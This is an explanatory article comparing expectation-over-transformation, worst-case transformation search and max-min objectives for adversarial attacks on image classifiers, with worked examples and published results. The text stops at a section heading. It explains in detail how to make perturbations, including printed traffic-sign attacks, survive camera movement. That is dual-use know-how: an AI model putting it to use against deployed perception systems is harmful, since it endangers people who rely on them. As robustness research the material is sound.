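# Average-case and worst-case objectives over image transformations in adversarial attacks

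## Background: attacks, transformations and three optimization problems

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier's view of the object usually also varies in ways nobody designed, such as when the camera tilts or the car carrying it gets closer. An attacker can look for a change that still works under this variation, or can drop the designed change and rely on the variation alone, because a modest rotation or shift is sometimes enough to cause an error. Either way, the attacker needs a way to score many possible views together. Researchers have mostly used the average over the views or the single worst view.

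A *transformation* is a change to the whole image or object before it reaches the model, such as a rotation, shift, rescaling or new viewpoint. A *perturbation* is a change to pixels, texture or shape that the attacker designs and then keeps fixed.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of numbers, three per pixel for a color image, and outputs a probability for each label on a list. The output depends on the model's parameters, often millions of numbers set during training. The *loss* measures how badly the output fits the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

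The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could vary. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that number increases slightly. Training uses the slopes with respect to the parameters to adjust them repeatedly so that the loss falls. An attack uses the slopes with respect to the input. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attacker who holds the parameters fixed and searches a set of allowed perturbations to the input for the one that raises the loss most.

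An *adversarial example* is an input found by this search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they obtained by maximizing the network's prediction error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an image that looks like the original to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label that the attacker chose in advance.

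*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model to explain how invisible changes to an image can change a network's output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so a step of 0.007 in each can raise the score by about 1,054 times m. Goodfellow and colleagues used that step size, the smallest that an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argued that they behave linearly enough for the attack to work.

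### Why the perturbation fails when the camera moves

The sum is large only because each small change is multiplied by the weight it was chosen for, so shifting the perturbation can remove its effect. For example, if four inputs have weights +1, +1, −1, −1, a perturbation of +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 changes the score by 0.4. Shifting the perturbation one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives −0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, which leaves the score unchanged.

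Sliding the image moves the object as well as the perturbation, but the model usually still recognizes the object when the perturbation stops working. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed that training on objects at many positions and sizes makes a network tolerant of a moved object, and that this tolerance does not extend to a moved perturbation. They tested the idea on AlexNet, an early deep network, with photographs from the ImageNet collection. AlexNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 78.4% of the images. This fell to 0.5% after they added to each image the smallest perturbation they could find that caused an error. Cropping each perturbed image to the object, which changes the object's position and scale in the network's input, raised it to 78.0%.

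That recovery overstates how well cropping defends the model, because the smallest perturbation that works can fail if it is weakened even slightly. Against perturbations of a fixed strength that were still invisible or nearly so, cropping recovered between 30 and 40 percentage points. Luo and colleagues also found that an attacker could fool the model again by computing the perturbation for the cropped image, but only until the defender switched to a different crop.

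Physical attacks are subject to more of this variation than digital ones. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu et al., 2022) separates digital attacks, in which the attacker edits pixels after the camera has captured them, from physical attacks, in which the attacker alters the object or interferes with the camera's imaging. In a physical attack, distance, angle and lighting distort the pattern before it reaches the model. Printing also adds color errors, as *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes for traffic signs.

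Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured how distance changes the effect of a perturbation. They printed stop signs on A4 paper, with and without perturbations, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. At 0.5 meters, YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, recognized 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the signs perturbed by an iterative gradient attack. At 1.5 meters, it recognized 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones. The perturbation made little difference at that distance, but YOLO also missed most of the clean signs.

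Distance sometimes made an attack more effective. Against a separate traffic-sign classifier, a one-step gradient attack produced a coarser perturbation that cut recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 meters and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 meters. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and is weaker at others. They asked whether anyone could build examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

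In Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, the network Inception v3 labels a photograph of a cat "guacamole" after each pixel value is changed by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The attack fails when the altered picture is rotated by 22.5 degrees. Athalye then optimized a new perturbation for its average effect over rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction, and the picture kept the label "guacamole" when rotated. The new perturbation could also change each pixel value by up to 8/255, four times the earlier limit, so the two attempts differ in more than their objective.

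### Rotation and shift as three numbers

To optimize over transformations, one has to write them as numbers. Engstrom and colleagues use three: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the center of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

For example, suppose an image is rotated by 30 degrees, with cosine 0.866 and sine 0.5, and shifted by (5, −10). The pixel at (40, 30) moves to u′ = 34.64 − 15 + 5 = 24.64 and v′ = 20 + 25.98 − 10 = 35.98. That is a distance of about 16 pixels, while the pixel at the center moves only by the shift, about 11 pixels. A perturbation that depends on exact positions is therefore displaced by a different amount at every point.

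The new position (24.64, 35.98) does not fall on the pixel grid. Engstrom and colleagues compute the pixel values by bilinear interpolation, which averages the four nearest pixels, giving nearer ones more weight. Interpolation blurs fine patterns a little. It also makes the output vary smoothly with θ, δu and δv, so the loss has a gradient with respect to these parameters as well as the pixels.

### The three problems

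Below, x is the original image, d is a perturbation, t is a transformation and L is the model's loss on the correct label. The attacker wants L to be high. For a targeted attack, the log-probability of the attacker's chosen label replaces L, and each problem keeps the same structure.

**Expectation over transformation (EOT).** The attacker chooses one perturbation for its average effect:

maximize over d: the mean, over t drawn from T, of L(t(x + d))

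Here T, the transformation distribution, is the set of transformations under consideration together with the probability of each. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. Some limit on d is necessary, because otherwise the attacker could paint a different object. The method limits the average distance between t(x + d) and t(x), the images the classifier receives. This matters when x is the surface texture of a solid object and t renders that object from some viewpoint, because the change in the texture then differs from the visible change in the picture. The method is still in use, and *AdvScene* (2026) describes adversarial patches optimized over eight randomly transformed views at each step.

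**Worst-case transformation search.** There is no perturbation. The attacker looks through the allowed transformations for the most damaging one:

maximize over t: L(t(x))

Engstrom and colleagues studied this problem for rotations and shifts, which can sharply lower a model's accuracy without adding a designed pattern to the image. A limit on pixel changes would make little sense here, because a photograph turned by a few degrees looks much the same to a person even though nearly every pixel value may differ. They instead limited the transformation itself, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. The search covers only three numbers (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), whereas a pixel perturbation of a color photograph has a hundred thousand or more.

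**The max-min attack.** The attacker again chooses one perturbation, but judges it by the transformation under which it works least well:

maximize over d: the minimum, over t, of L(t(x + d))

In practice, researchers solve softened versions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, group the transformations into categories such as rotation, lightening and translation, then average within each category and look for the worst one. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, work with solid objects. They search for a small set of transformations that harm the attack most, then average over that set. They reason that an example that withstands the most harmful transformations will also withstand milder ones, which holds if the search finds the most harmful ones.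 The loss has many local peaks as the transformation varies, so they look for a varied set rather than rely on a single answer.

| Problem | Who picks the image change | Who picks the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | The attacker, in advance | Chance, by draws from T |
| Worst-case transformation search | Nobody; the image has no perturbation | The attacker |
| Max-min attack | The attacker, in advance | An imagined opponent of the attacker |

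The opponent in the last row is a hypothetical one, included to make the attacker cautious. In practice, for example, the angle of a street camera is not chosen to make a sticker fail.

### Two opposite meanings of "worst case"

In worst-case transformation search, the worst case is the view in which the model does worst, which is bad for the defender. In the max-min attack, it is the view in which the perturbation is least effective, which is the defender's best view. The following example uses invented losses. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, so that it errs whenever its loss exceeds 0.69, the loss when it gives the correct label a probability of one half.

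| Loss on the correct label | Upright | Turned left | Turned right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Perturbation A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.90 |
| Perturbation B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.03 |

Worst-case transformation search on the unaltered image returns the left turn, where the loss is 0.9 and the model is wrong. For an attacker who has printed perturbation A, the worst case is the right turn, where the loss is 0.3 and the model is correct. EOT selects A because its mean loss is higher. The max-min attack selects B because its lowest loss is 0.8, compared with 0.3 for A. B fools the model in all three views, while A fools it in two but by a much wider margin.

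Much of the confusion in comparing results comes from mixing these meanings, and published papers use "worst-case" in different senses. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "worst-case perturbations", meaning pixel changes that are worst for the model. Engstrom and colleagues also mean worst for the model when they apply the term to transformations. Miao and colleagues use "worst-case transformations" to mean the ones that are worst for the attack.

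The symbols can also be misleading, because papers define the loss differently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) poses a min-max problem in which the defender minimizes the loss by training and the attacker maximizes it. Wang and colleagues also write a min-max problem, but their attacker does the minimizing, because their "attack loss" is low when the attack succeeds. Their signs are therefore the reverse of those in the max-min formula above.

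A more thorough search over transformations can only lower a model's measured worst-case accuracy or a perturbation's measured worst-case success. A weak search therefore overstates the model's robustness in the first kind of study and the attack's strength in the second. "The worst-case attack" could mean either the max-min attack or worst-case transformation search, so a comparison with EOT is meaningful only if it specifies which. EOT and the max-min attack can be compared directly, since each produces a perturbation that has to work under views the attacker does not control. In worst-case transformation search, the attacker chooses the view but cannot add a perturbation.

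A defender can train the model to lower either its average loss over random transformations, which is ordinary data augmentation, or its loss under the worst allowed transformation of each training image.

An attacker who prints a sign or paints an object needs to know whether the attack's average or minimum performance over simulated transformations better predicts what happens when a real camera moves past. A defender needs to know what protection to infer from a model's results against each objective, since an attack may need to succeed in most views or in only one.

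## How the average and the worst case are related mathematically

In another example, an attacker has designed two perturbations, again called A and B, each meant to make a classifier output one chosen label. The camera will see the object from one of five equally likely views.

| Chance of success | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | View 5 | Mean | Worst view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
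| Perturbation A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.812 | 0.10 |
| Perturbation B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each number is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's label, treated here as the chance that the attack succeeds. This is a simplification, because a classifier that always reports its most probable label would report the attacker's label for B in every view. A has the higher mean success, so an attacker who maximizes the mean should print A. B does better in its worst view, so an attacker who maximizes the minimum should print B.

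### Averaging logarithms gives failing views more weight

EOT is usually written, as in Athalye and colleagues, to maximize the average logarithm of the target label's probability rather than the average probability. This is the same as minimizing the average of −ln p. The value of −ln p is 0.010 at p = 0.99, 0.288 at p = 0.75 and 2.303 at p = 0.10. The average is 0.469 for A and 0.288 for B, so EOT selects B, as the max-min attack does, although A succeeds more often.

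The logarithm does this because it is steep at small probabilities. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers −ln p by 0.095, but raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers −ln p by only 0.010.

An attack changes the pixels, which changes the model's *logits*, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. With two labels, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin by which the target's logit exceeds the other one. The slope of −ln p with respect to z is −(1 − p). *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) derives the version for many labels, in which the gradient pushes the image away from each non-target label in proportion to that label's probability. For A, 1 − p is 0.01 in each of the first four views and 0.90 in the fifth. If the pixels affect the margin about equally in every view, the fifth view has 90 times as much influence on the next step as any other.

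To work out the size of this effect for A and B, let w be the share of the time that the camera sees the fifth view, with the other four sharing the rest equally. A's success rate is 0.99 − 0.89w, which stays above B's 0.75 until w reaches 27%. A's average log loss is 0.010 + 2.293w, which passes B's 0.288 when w is 12%. When w is between 12% and 27%, EOT selects B even though A succeeds more often.

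EOT therefore gives more weight to hard views, but only with the log loss. If the attacker averages the target probability p itself, the slope with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. In a view where p is 0.001, the slope is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 for the log loss. A loss that saturates in this way gives little weight to the views in which the attack is furthest from working. It also gives the attacker only a small gradient at the start, since an unaltered image usually has a target probability near zero in every view.

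In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) examined the same choice for training. The log loss weights each training image by one over the probability the model gives its label, so difficult images count for more. A loss linear in the probability removes that weighting, which helps when some labels are wrong but slows learning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the linear loss reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while the log loss reached 39.92% in seven. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) still describe the linear loss as difficult to optimize.

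Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed the family of losses (1 − p^s)/s, which ranges from the log loss in the limit as s goes to 0 to a loss linear in p at s = 1. The higher-ranked of A and B changes from B to A at an s of about 0.57.

Some attackers choose a loss that never levels off. Weng and colleagues studied perturbations that have to fool a model other than the one used to compute them, for which a larger margin helps. The log loss stops increasing the margin once the target label is almost certain. A loss equal to minus the target's logit keeps increasing it, and perturbations made with this loss transferred much better in their tests. In EOT, however, raising the score in a view that already fools the model counts as much under this loss as raising it in one that doesn't. If the attacker averages margins, A scores 3.24 and B scores 1.10.

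For untargeted attacks, the average leans the other way, giving more weight to the views where the attack already succeeds. The attacker now maximizes −ln of the *correct* label's probability. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that the gradient of this loss vanishes where the model is nearly certain of the correct label, which is where the attack is failing. With only two labels, A leaves the correct label a probability of 0.01 in four views and 0.90 in the fifth, so each of the four successful views has about ten times the influence of the failing one.

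| Quantity averaged over the views | A | B | Better for the attacker | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target label | 0.812 | 0.75 | Higher | A |
| −ln of the target label's probability | 0.469 | 0.288 | Lower | B |
| Margin of the target label (two labels) | 3.24 | 1.10 | Higher | A |
| −ln of the correct label's probability (two labels) | 3.71 | 1.39 | Higher | A |

The vanishing gradient can stop an attack altogether. Croce and Hein ran a standard gradient attack on a model whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient came out as zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, made the attack much more effective. Across 43 models trained to resist small pixel changes, they found an average accuracy of 54.84% under a gradient attack with the log loss and 50.42% under the same attack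 with a margin loss. None of these tests involved transformations, but the same gradients enter the average when EOT is untargeted. An attacker can restore the emphasis on views where the attack still fails by capping the loss, so that a view stops contributing once the model is clearly wrong.

Two papers that both report using EOT may therefore have weighted hard views in opposite ways. The difference between EOT and a max-min attack also depends on the loss inside the average, and it may be small with a targeted log loss.

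### What random draws can reveal about a worst case

The simplest way to look for a worst view is worst-of-k, which means drawing k transformations at random and keeping the one with the highest loss. Suppose a fraction p of the transformation distribution lies in a failure region. One draw misses the region with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is

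1 − (1 − p)^k

For A, the failing view has p = 0.2, so ten draws include it 89% of the time. In the other 11% of cases, the attacker sees ten results of 0.99 and has no sign that A ever fails. Rarer failures are much harder to find. A lattice of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 points, and if exactly one of them fails, ten draws include it about 1.3% of the time.

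| Size of the failure region | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 1/100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1/775 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% | about 2,320 |

A grid search over the same lattice is certain to find the failing point with only 775 evaluations, because it tries each point exactly once. It can still miss a failure between the lattice points.

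The formula also gives an upper bound on the size of the failure region when k draws produce no failure. With 95% confidence, the region is smaller than 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. This bound is 26% of the distribution after ten draws without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000. Sampling can thus limit how common failures are, but it cannot rule them out or limit how bad an unseen failure might be. Limiting the severity requires an assumption about how the loss changes between the sampled transformations. For example, if the loss can change by at most 0.1 per degree of rotation and every angle is within one degree of a tested one, the true maximum is at most 0.1 above the highest loss found.

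Worst-of-k is better understood as an estimate of a high percentile of the loss than of its maximum. On average, 1/(k + 1) of the transformation distribution has a higher loss than the worst of k draws, or about 9% for k = 10. How close the worst draw is to the maximum depends on how much the loss rises over that remaining 9%.

An average is much easier to estimate than a worst case. If an attack succeeds in 80% of views, the standard error of its estimated success rate is 13 percentage points with ten draws and 1.3 points with 1,000, regardless of how many parameters the transformations have. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) proposes a measure of robustness that can be estimated from samples without bias, meaning that the estimates are correct on average. A single estimate can still be off by chance, so the paper adds a lower bound for anyone who needs a guarantee.

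### A scale of powers

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that people usually want something between the two extremes. In their view, a worst case can exaggerate the importance of regions so small that they almost never come up, while an average can miss regions that are small but large enough to matter. They raise the loss to a power q, average it over the distribution, and take the q-th root:

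(mean of L^q)^(1/q)

The power mean of the loss L over random transformations, (E[L^q])^(1/q), is the ordinary average at q = 1 and approaches the largest loss as q grows. If the largest loss M occurs with probability w, the power mean is close to M·w^(1/q) for large q, and w^(1/q) approaches 1. With a continuous distribution, the limit ignores any set of transformations with probability zero, such as a single exact angle. This makes no difference when the loss is smooth, because neighboring angles give almost the same loss.

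To apply this to A and B, let the loss be the attacker's chance of failure. A's loss is 0.01 in four views and 0.90 in the fifth, and B's is 0.25 in all five. A's value is 0.188 at q = 1, 0.403 at q = 2, 0.766 at q = 10 and 0.886 at q = 100, and it approaches 0.90 as q grows. B's value is 0.25 at every q. A defender can use the same formula with the model's loss in place of the attacker's chance of failure, as Rice and colleagues did. A high loss in a view then means the model does badly there.

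With a large q, random draws estimate the formula poorly, because the average depends on a few high losses that the draws may never hit. Rice and colleagues use a technique called path sampling, which relies on the following identity. Let Z(t) be the mean of L^t. Then Z(0) = 1, and the derivative of ln Z(t) is the mean of ln L when one draws transformations with probability proportional to L^t times their original probability. Integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the desired value. In practice, the method works as follows:

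1. Set t to 0 and draw a transformation from the original distribution.
2. Raise t in small equal steps up to q. At each step, draw another transformation, favoring high losses more strongly as t rises.
3. Take the geometric mean of all the losses drawn.

For A, the chance of drawing the fifth view rises from 20% at t = 0 to 96% at t = 1. Nobody can list the probabilities like this for a continuous range of transformations, so the method proposes small random moves, accepts or rejects each one according to how the loss changes, and follows the gradient where there is one.

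Rice and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One group of tests changed pixel values by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other applied horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, rescaling by up to 10% and crops of up to four pixels. The table gives the path-sampling estimates of the model's loss, averaged over test images.

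| What varies | How they trained the model | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Unaltered images | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Pixels | Random pixel changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Pixels | Worst pixel changes found by gradient search | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| Transformations | Unaltered images | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
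| Transformations | Random transformations | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

For pixel changes, the ranking depends on q, as it does for A and B. The model trained on random changes has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and the one trained on worst-case changes has the lowest from q = 100 upward. For transformations, training on random draws lowered both the average loss (by 58%) and the highest loss found (by 64%). Rice and colleagues did not include a model trained on worst-case transformations in that test, so it is unclear whether one would have done even better.

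At q = 1,000, a plain random estimate from 500 draws is always within 1% of the highest loss among those draws, so it is practically worst-of-500. For the model trained on unaltered images, this estimate was 3.865 over transformations, or 69% of the highest loss found by guided search. Over pixel changes, it was 1.216, or about 7% of the highest loss found. The percentages probably differ because the transformations have only about five parameters, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a random change to thousands of values almost never resembles a designed perturbation. Worst-of-k is therefore a far more reasonable method for rotations and shifts than for pixels. However, the 69% does not compare equal amounts of computation, because the guided search over transformations took 20 steps for each of its 500 samples.

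Rice and colleagues also trained models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to minimize the loss at a given q. With q = 1,000, path sampling produced a model whose highest loss under a gradient attack was 1.646, compared with 3.488 for random sampling with the same number of evaluations. They found that the method required too much computation to apply fully to CIFAR-10.

### Setting aside the worst views, or averaging over them

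It is hard to choose q. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object that q has no clear relationship to the resulting robustness. They prefer a quantile, which they use to train models that are correct on all but a small fraction of perturbations. The *quantile objective* with tolerance ρ is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the transformations.

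With a tolerance of 20%, A's quantile loss excludes its fifth view and is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for B. With a tolerance of 19%, it includes that view and is 0.90. A quantile is therefore awkward to optimize, since a tiny change in the tolerance or in the distribution can reverse the choice between A and B.

As the tolerance goes to zero, the quantile becomes the maximum, but it does not become the average at the other end. At a tolerance of one half it is the median, which equals the mean only for some distributions. For A, the median loss is 0.01 and the mean is 0.188. Robey and colleagues instead define their objective to be the average when ρ = 1.

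A quantile also doesn't reflect how bad the excluded cases are. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) compares two designs with uncertain costs. In 80% of cases, the cost stays below 0.106 for the first design and 0.122 for the second, so the quantile favors the first. But the average cost in the worst 20% of cases is 0.404 for the first and 0.230 for the second, which favors the second.

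That second measure is the *mean over the worst fraction* of cases. Royset calls it the superquantile, and it is usually called conditional value-at-risk in finance. If β is the fraction of cases included, the measure equals the average at β = 1 and approaches the maximum as β shrinks to zero. A's loss by this measure is 0.188 at β = 1, 0.307 at β = 0.6, 0.455 at β = 0.4 and 0.90 at β = 0.2. The last value is already the maximum, because the worst view makes up a fifth of the distribution.

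One can compute it without sorting the cases:

minimum over c of: c + (1/β) × the mean of max(0, L − c)

The number c is a threshold, and only the excess above it counts. For A with β = 0.4, the best threshold is 0.01. The fifth view exceeds it by 0.89 and occurs a fifth of the time, so the mean excess is 0.178. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.445, and adding the threshold gives 0.455. An attacker can adjust c and the perturbation together by gradient steps, which is much easier than working with a quantile, which changes in jumps. Robey and colleagues minimize the result because it is never below the corresponding quantile.

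Sampling still limits how accurately these objectives can be estimated. With β = 1%, only about ten of 1,000 random draws fall in the worst fraction, and the estimate depends on those alone. The closer one of these objectives is to the maximum, the more draws it needs.

### A worst-case distribution in place of a worst-case point

Another approach is to keep the average but doubt the distribution. In *distributionally robust optimization*, the attacker names a set of plausible transformation distributions and judges a perturbation by its mean loss under the worst of them:

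minimize over d: the maximum, over distributions P in the set, of the mean loss under P

*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) compares the distributional problem with the ordinary worst-case problem. The ordinary problem looks for the worst single realization, which here is a transformation, while the distributional problem looks for the worst distribution in a set. The size of that set determines how much the two problems differ. If the set contains only the original distribution T, the distributional objective is the plain average. If it contains every distribution over the allowed views, the worst one puts all the probability on the most damaging view, and the objective is the maximum.

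Intermediate-sized sets of distributions reproduce some of the objectives above. Royset shows that the mean over the worst fraction β is the highest mean obtainable when no case may become more than 1/β times as likely as it was. With β = 0.4, a view's probability can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.5. The worst distribution for A gives 0.5 to the fifth view and 0.5 to the others combined, so the mean loss is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455, as before. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses the same equivalence for m equally likely cases and a worst fraction of n/m. An attacker who chooses β = 0.4 therefore guards against any view being up to 2.5 times as common as assumed.

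Instead of a hard limit, the attacker can charge a penalty for moving away from T. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the objective

(1/t) × ln(mean of e^(t·L))

which approaches the average as t goes to 0 and the maximum as t goes to infinity. They show that it equals the highest mean loss over all reweightings of the cases, minus 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new weights are from equal ones. Each case ends up with a weight proportional to e^(t·L). The fifth view's weight for A is 20% at t = 0, 38% at t = 1 and 96% at t = 5. Robey and colleagues warn that the gradient becomes unstable at large t when the model is a deep network. Attacks that learn weights over transformations as they go also belong to this family.

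*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes another case, in which the worst distribution is a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the original distribution and ε to unfavorable cases. If all of the weight ε can go to one view, A's mean loss is 0.188 + 0.712ε, which exceeds B's 0.25 when ε is above 8.7%.

| Objective | Equals the average when | Approaches the maximum when | A has the lower loss when |
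|---|---|---|---|
| Power norm, exponent q | q = 1 | q grows without limit | q is below about 1.25 |
| Quantile, tolerance ρ | Only for some distributions | ρ goes to 0 | ρ is at least 20% |
| Mean over the worst fraction β | β = 1 | β goes to 0 | β is above about 74% |
| Exponential tilt t | t goes to 0 | t grows without limit | t is below about 0.85 |
| Mixture with an unfavorable share ε | ε = 0 | ε goes to 1 | ε is below about 8.7% |

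For this pair, most of the objectives select B once they move modestly away from the average. The quantile is the exception because it can exclude the fifth view entirely.

### Which transformations occur, and how often

The mathematics assumes a given transformation distribution. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the true physical distribution would require a perfect model of every physical effect, so they optimize over an approximation. Royset recommends the expected value for decisions repeated many times with trusted probabilities, and the worst case when there is too little information to build a distribution. Someone who prints a single sign and can only guess where the camera will be is closer to the second situation, though a passing car's camera captures many frames and the attack may need to work in only some of them.

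A worst-case objective needs no probabilities, but the attacker still has to decide which views to include. Suppose the list gains a sixth view, almost edge-on, in which A succeeds with probability 0.04 and B with probability 0.02. A now has the better worst view, so the max-min attack switches from B to A because of a view in which both nearly always fail. If that view makes up 1% of the distribution, the mean success rates hardly change, at 0.804 for A and 0.743 for B. The average barely responds to a rare view, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed probabilities. An attacker who assumes that the original fifth view occurs 20% of the time, when it really occurs 30% of the time, will print A although B succeeds more often. Only measurements of real cameras and real objects can show which views to include and how often each occurs.

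## Digital experiments with rotation and translation as the whole attack

Without a designed perturbation, the attacker usually can't control which wrong label results, so attacks by worst-case transformation search are untargeted.

### The smallest transformation that changes a label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how far they had to transform an image before a classifier changed its label. This required a single scale for comparing different transformations, such as a rotation of five degrees and a shift of two pixels. They defined the distance between the original and transformed images as the length of the shortest path of gradual transformations connecting them, where a path's length is the sum of the small changes in the image along it. The pixel difference between the two images is a poor scale because it stops growing once a moved object no longer overlaps its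 old position.

Their algorithm searches a grid of transformations in order of distance from the unaltered image until one changes the label. The distance to that transformation is a worst-case measure for each image, and a classifier's score is the average of these distances over many images.

Two handwritten-digit classifiers with nearly the same error rate (0.7% and 0.8%) scored 1.7 and 2.1 for shifts, so accuracy on unaltered images does not determine robustness to transformations. On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard tested a three-layer network with combinations of shift, rotation and rescaling. For images with an average score or lower, a person could hardly tell the original from the transformed version that changed the network's label. The network was weak even for its time, misclassifying 22.7% of unaltered images.

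In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) defined one score as the distance to the nearest transformation that causes an error, and another as the distance at which random transformations cause errors half the time.

### A grid of 775 rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues used a measure that is easier to interpret, a model's accuracy under the worst rotation and shift within their limits. They limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They tested each image at all 775 points of the lattice described earlier and counted it as correct only if the model labeled it correctly at every point.

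They compared this grid search with worst-of-10 and with gradient search, which starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps in whichever direction raises the loss. The table shows the accuracy of models with standard training.

| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
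| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST model's average-case and worst-case error rates are very different. A random transformation causes an error about once in 17 tries, but about three quarters of the digits have at least one setting that causes an error. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images in their tests failed at only a few grid points, while a significant minority failed at 20% or more of them.

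The CIFAR-10 results also show that some images are misclassified more often than others. A single random transformation causes an error 39% of the time. If that rate were the same for every image, ten independent draws would leave under 1% of images correctly classified, but worst-of-10 left 20%. Some images must therefore be classified correctly under nearly all transformations, while others are misclassified under many.

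Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did, and combining the two lowered it the most. On MNIST, accuracy was 71% under the worst rotation alone, 90% under the worst shift alone and 26% under the worst combination. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 45%, 60% and 31%.

Worst-of-10 finds these failures with only ten queries to the model and no access to its parameters, and on CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy from 93% to 20%. Even the grid search may underestimate the drop in accuracy, since it tries ImageNet shifts only every 12 pixels and angles only every two degrees.

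Grid accuracy doesn't measure how often a camera would encounter a failure, since an image counts as a failure whether one of the 775 settings causes an error or 700 do. Accuracy under random transformations is closer to a frequency, but Engstrom and colleagues sampled angles and shifts uniformly within the limits, not from a distribution measured on real cameras.

### Why gradient search fails

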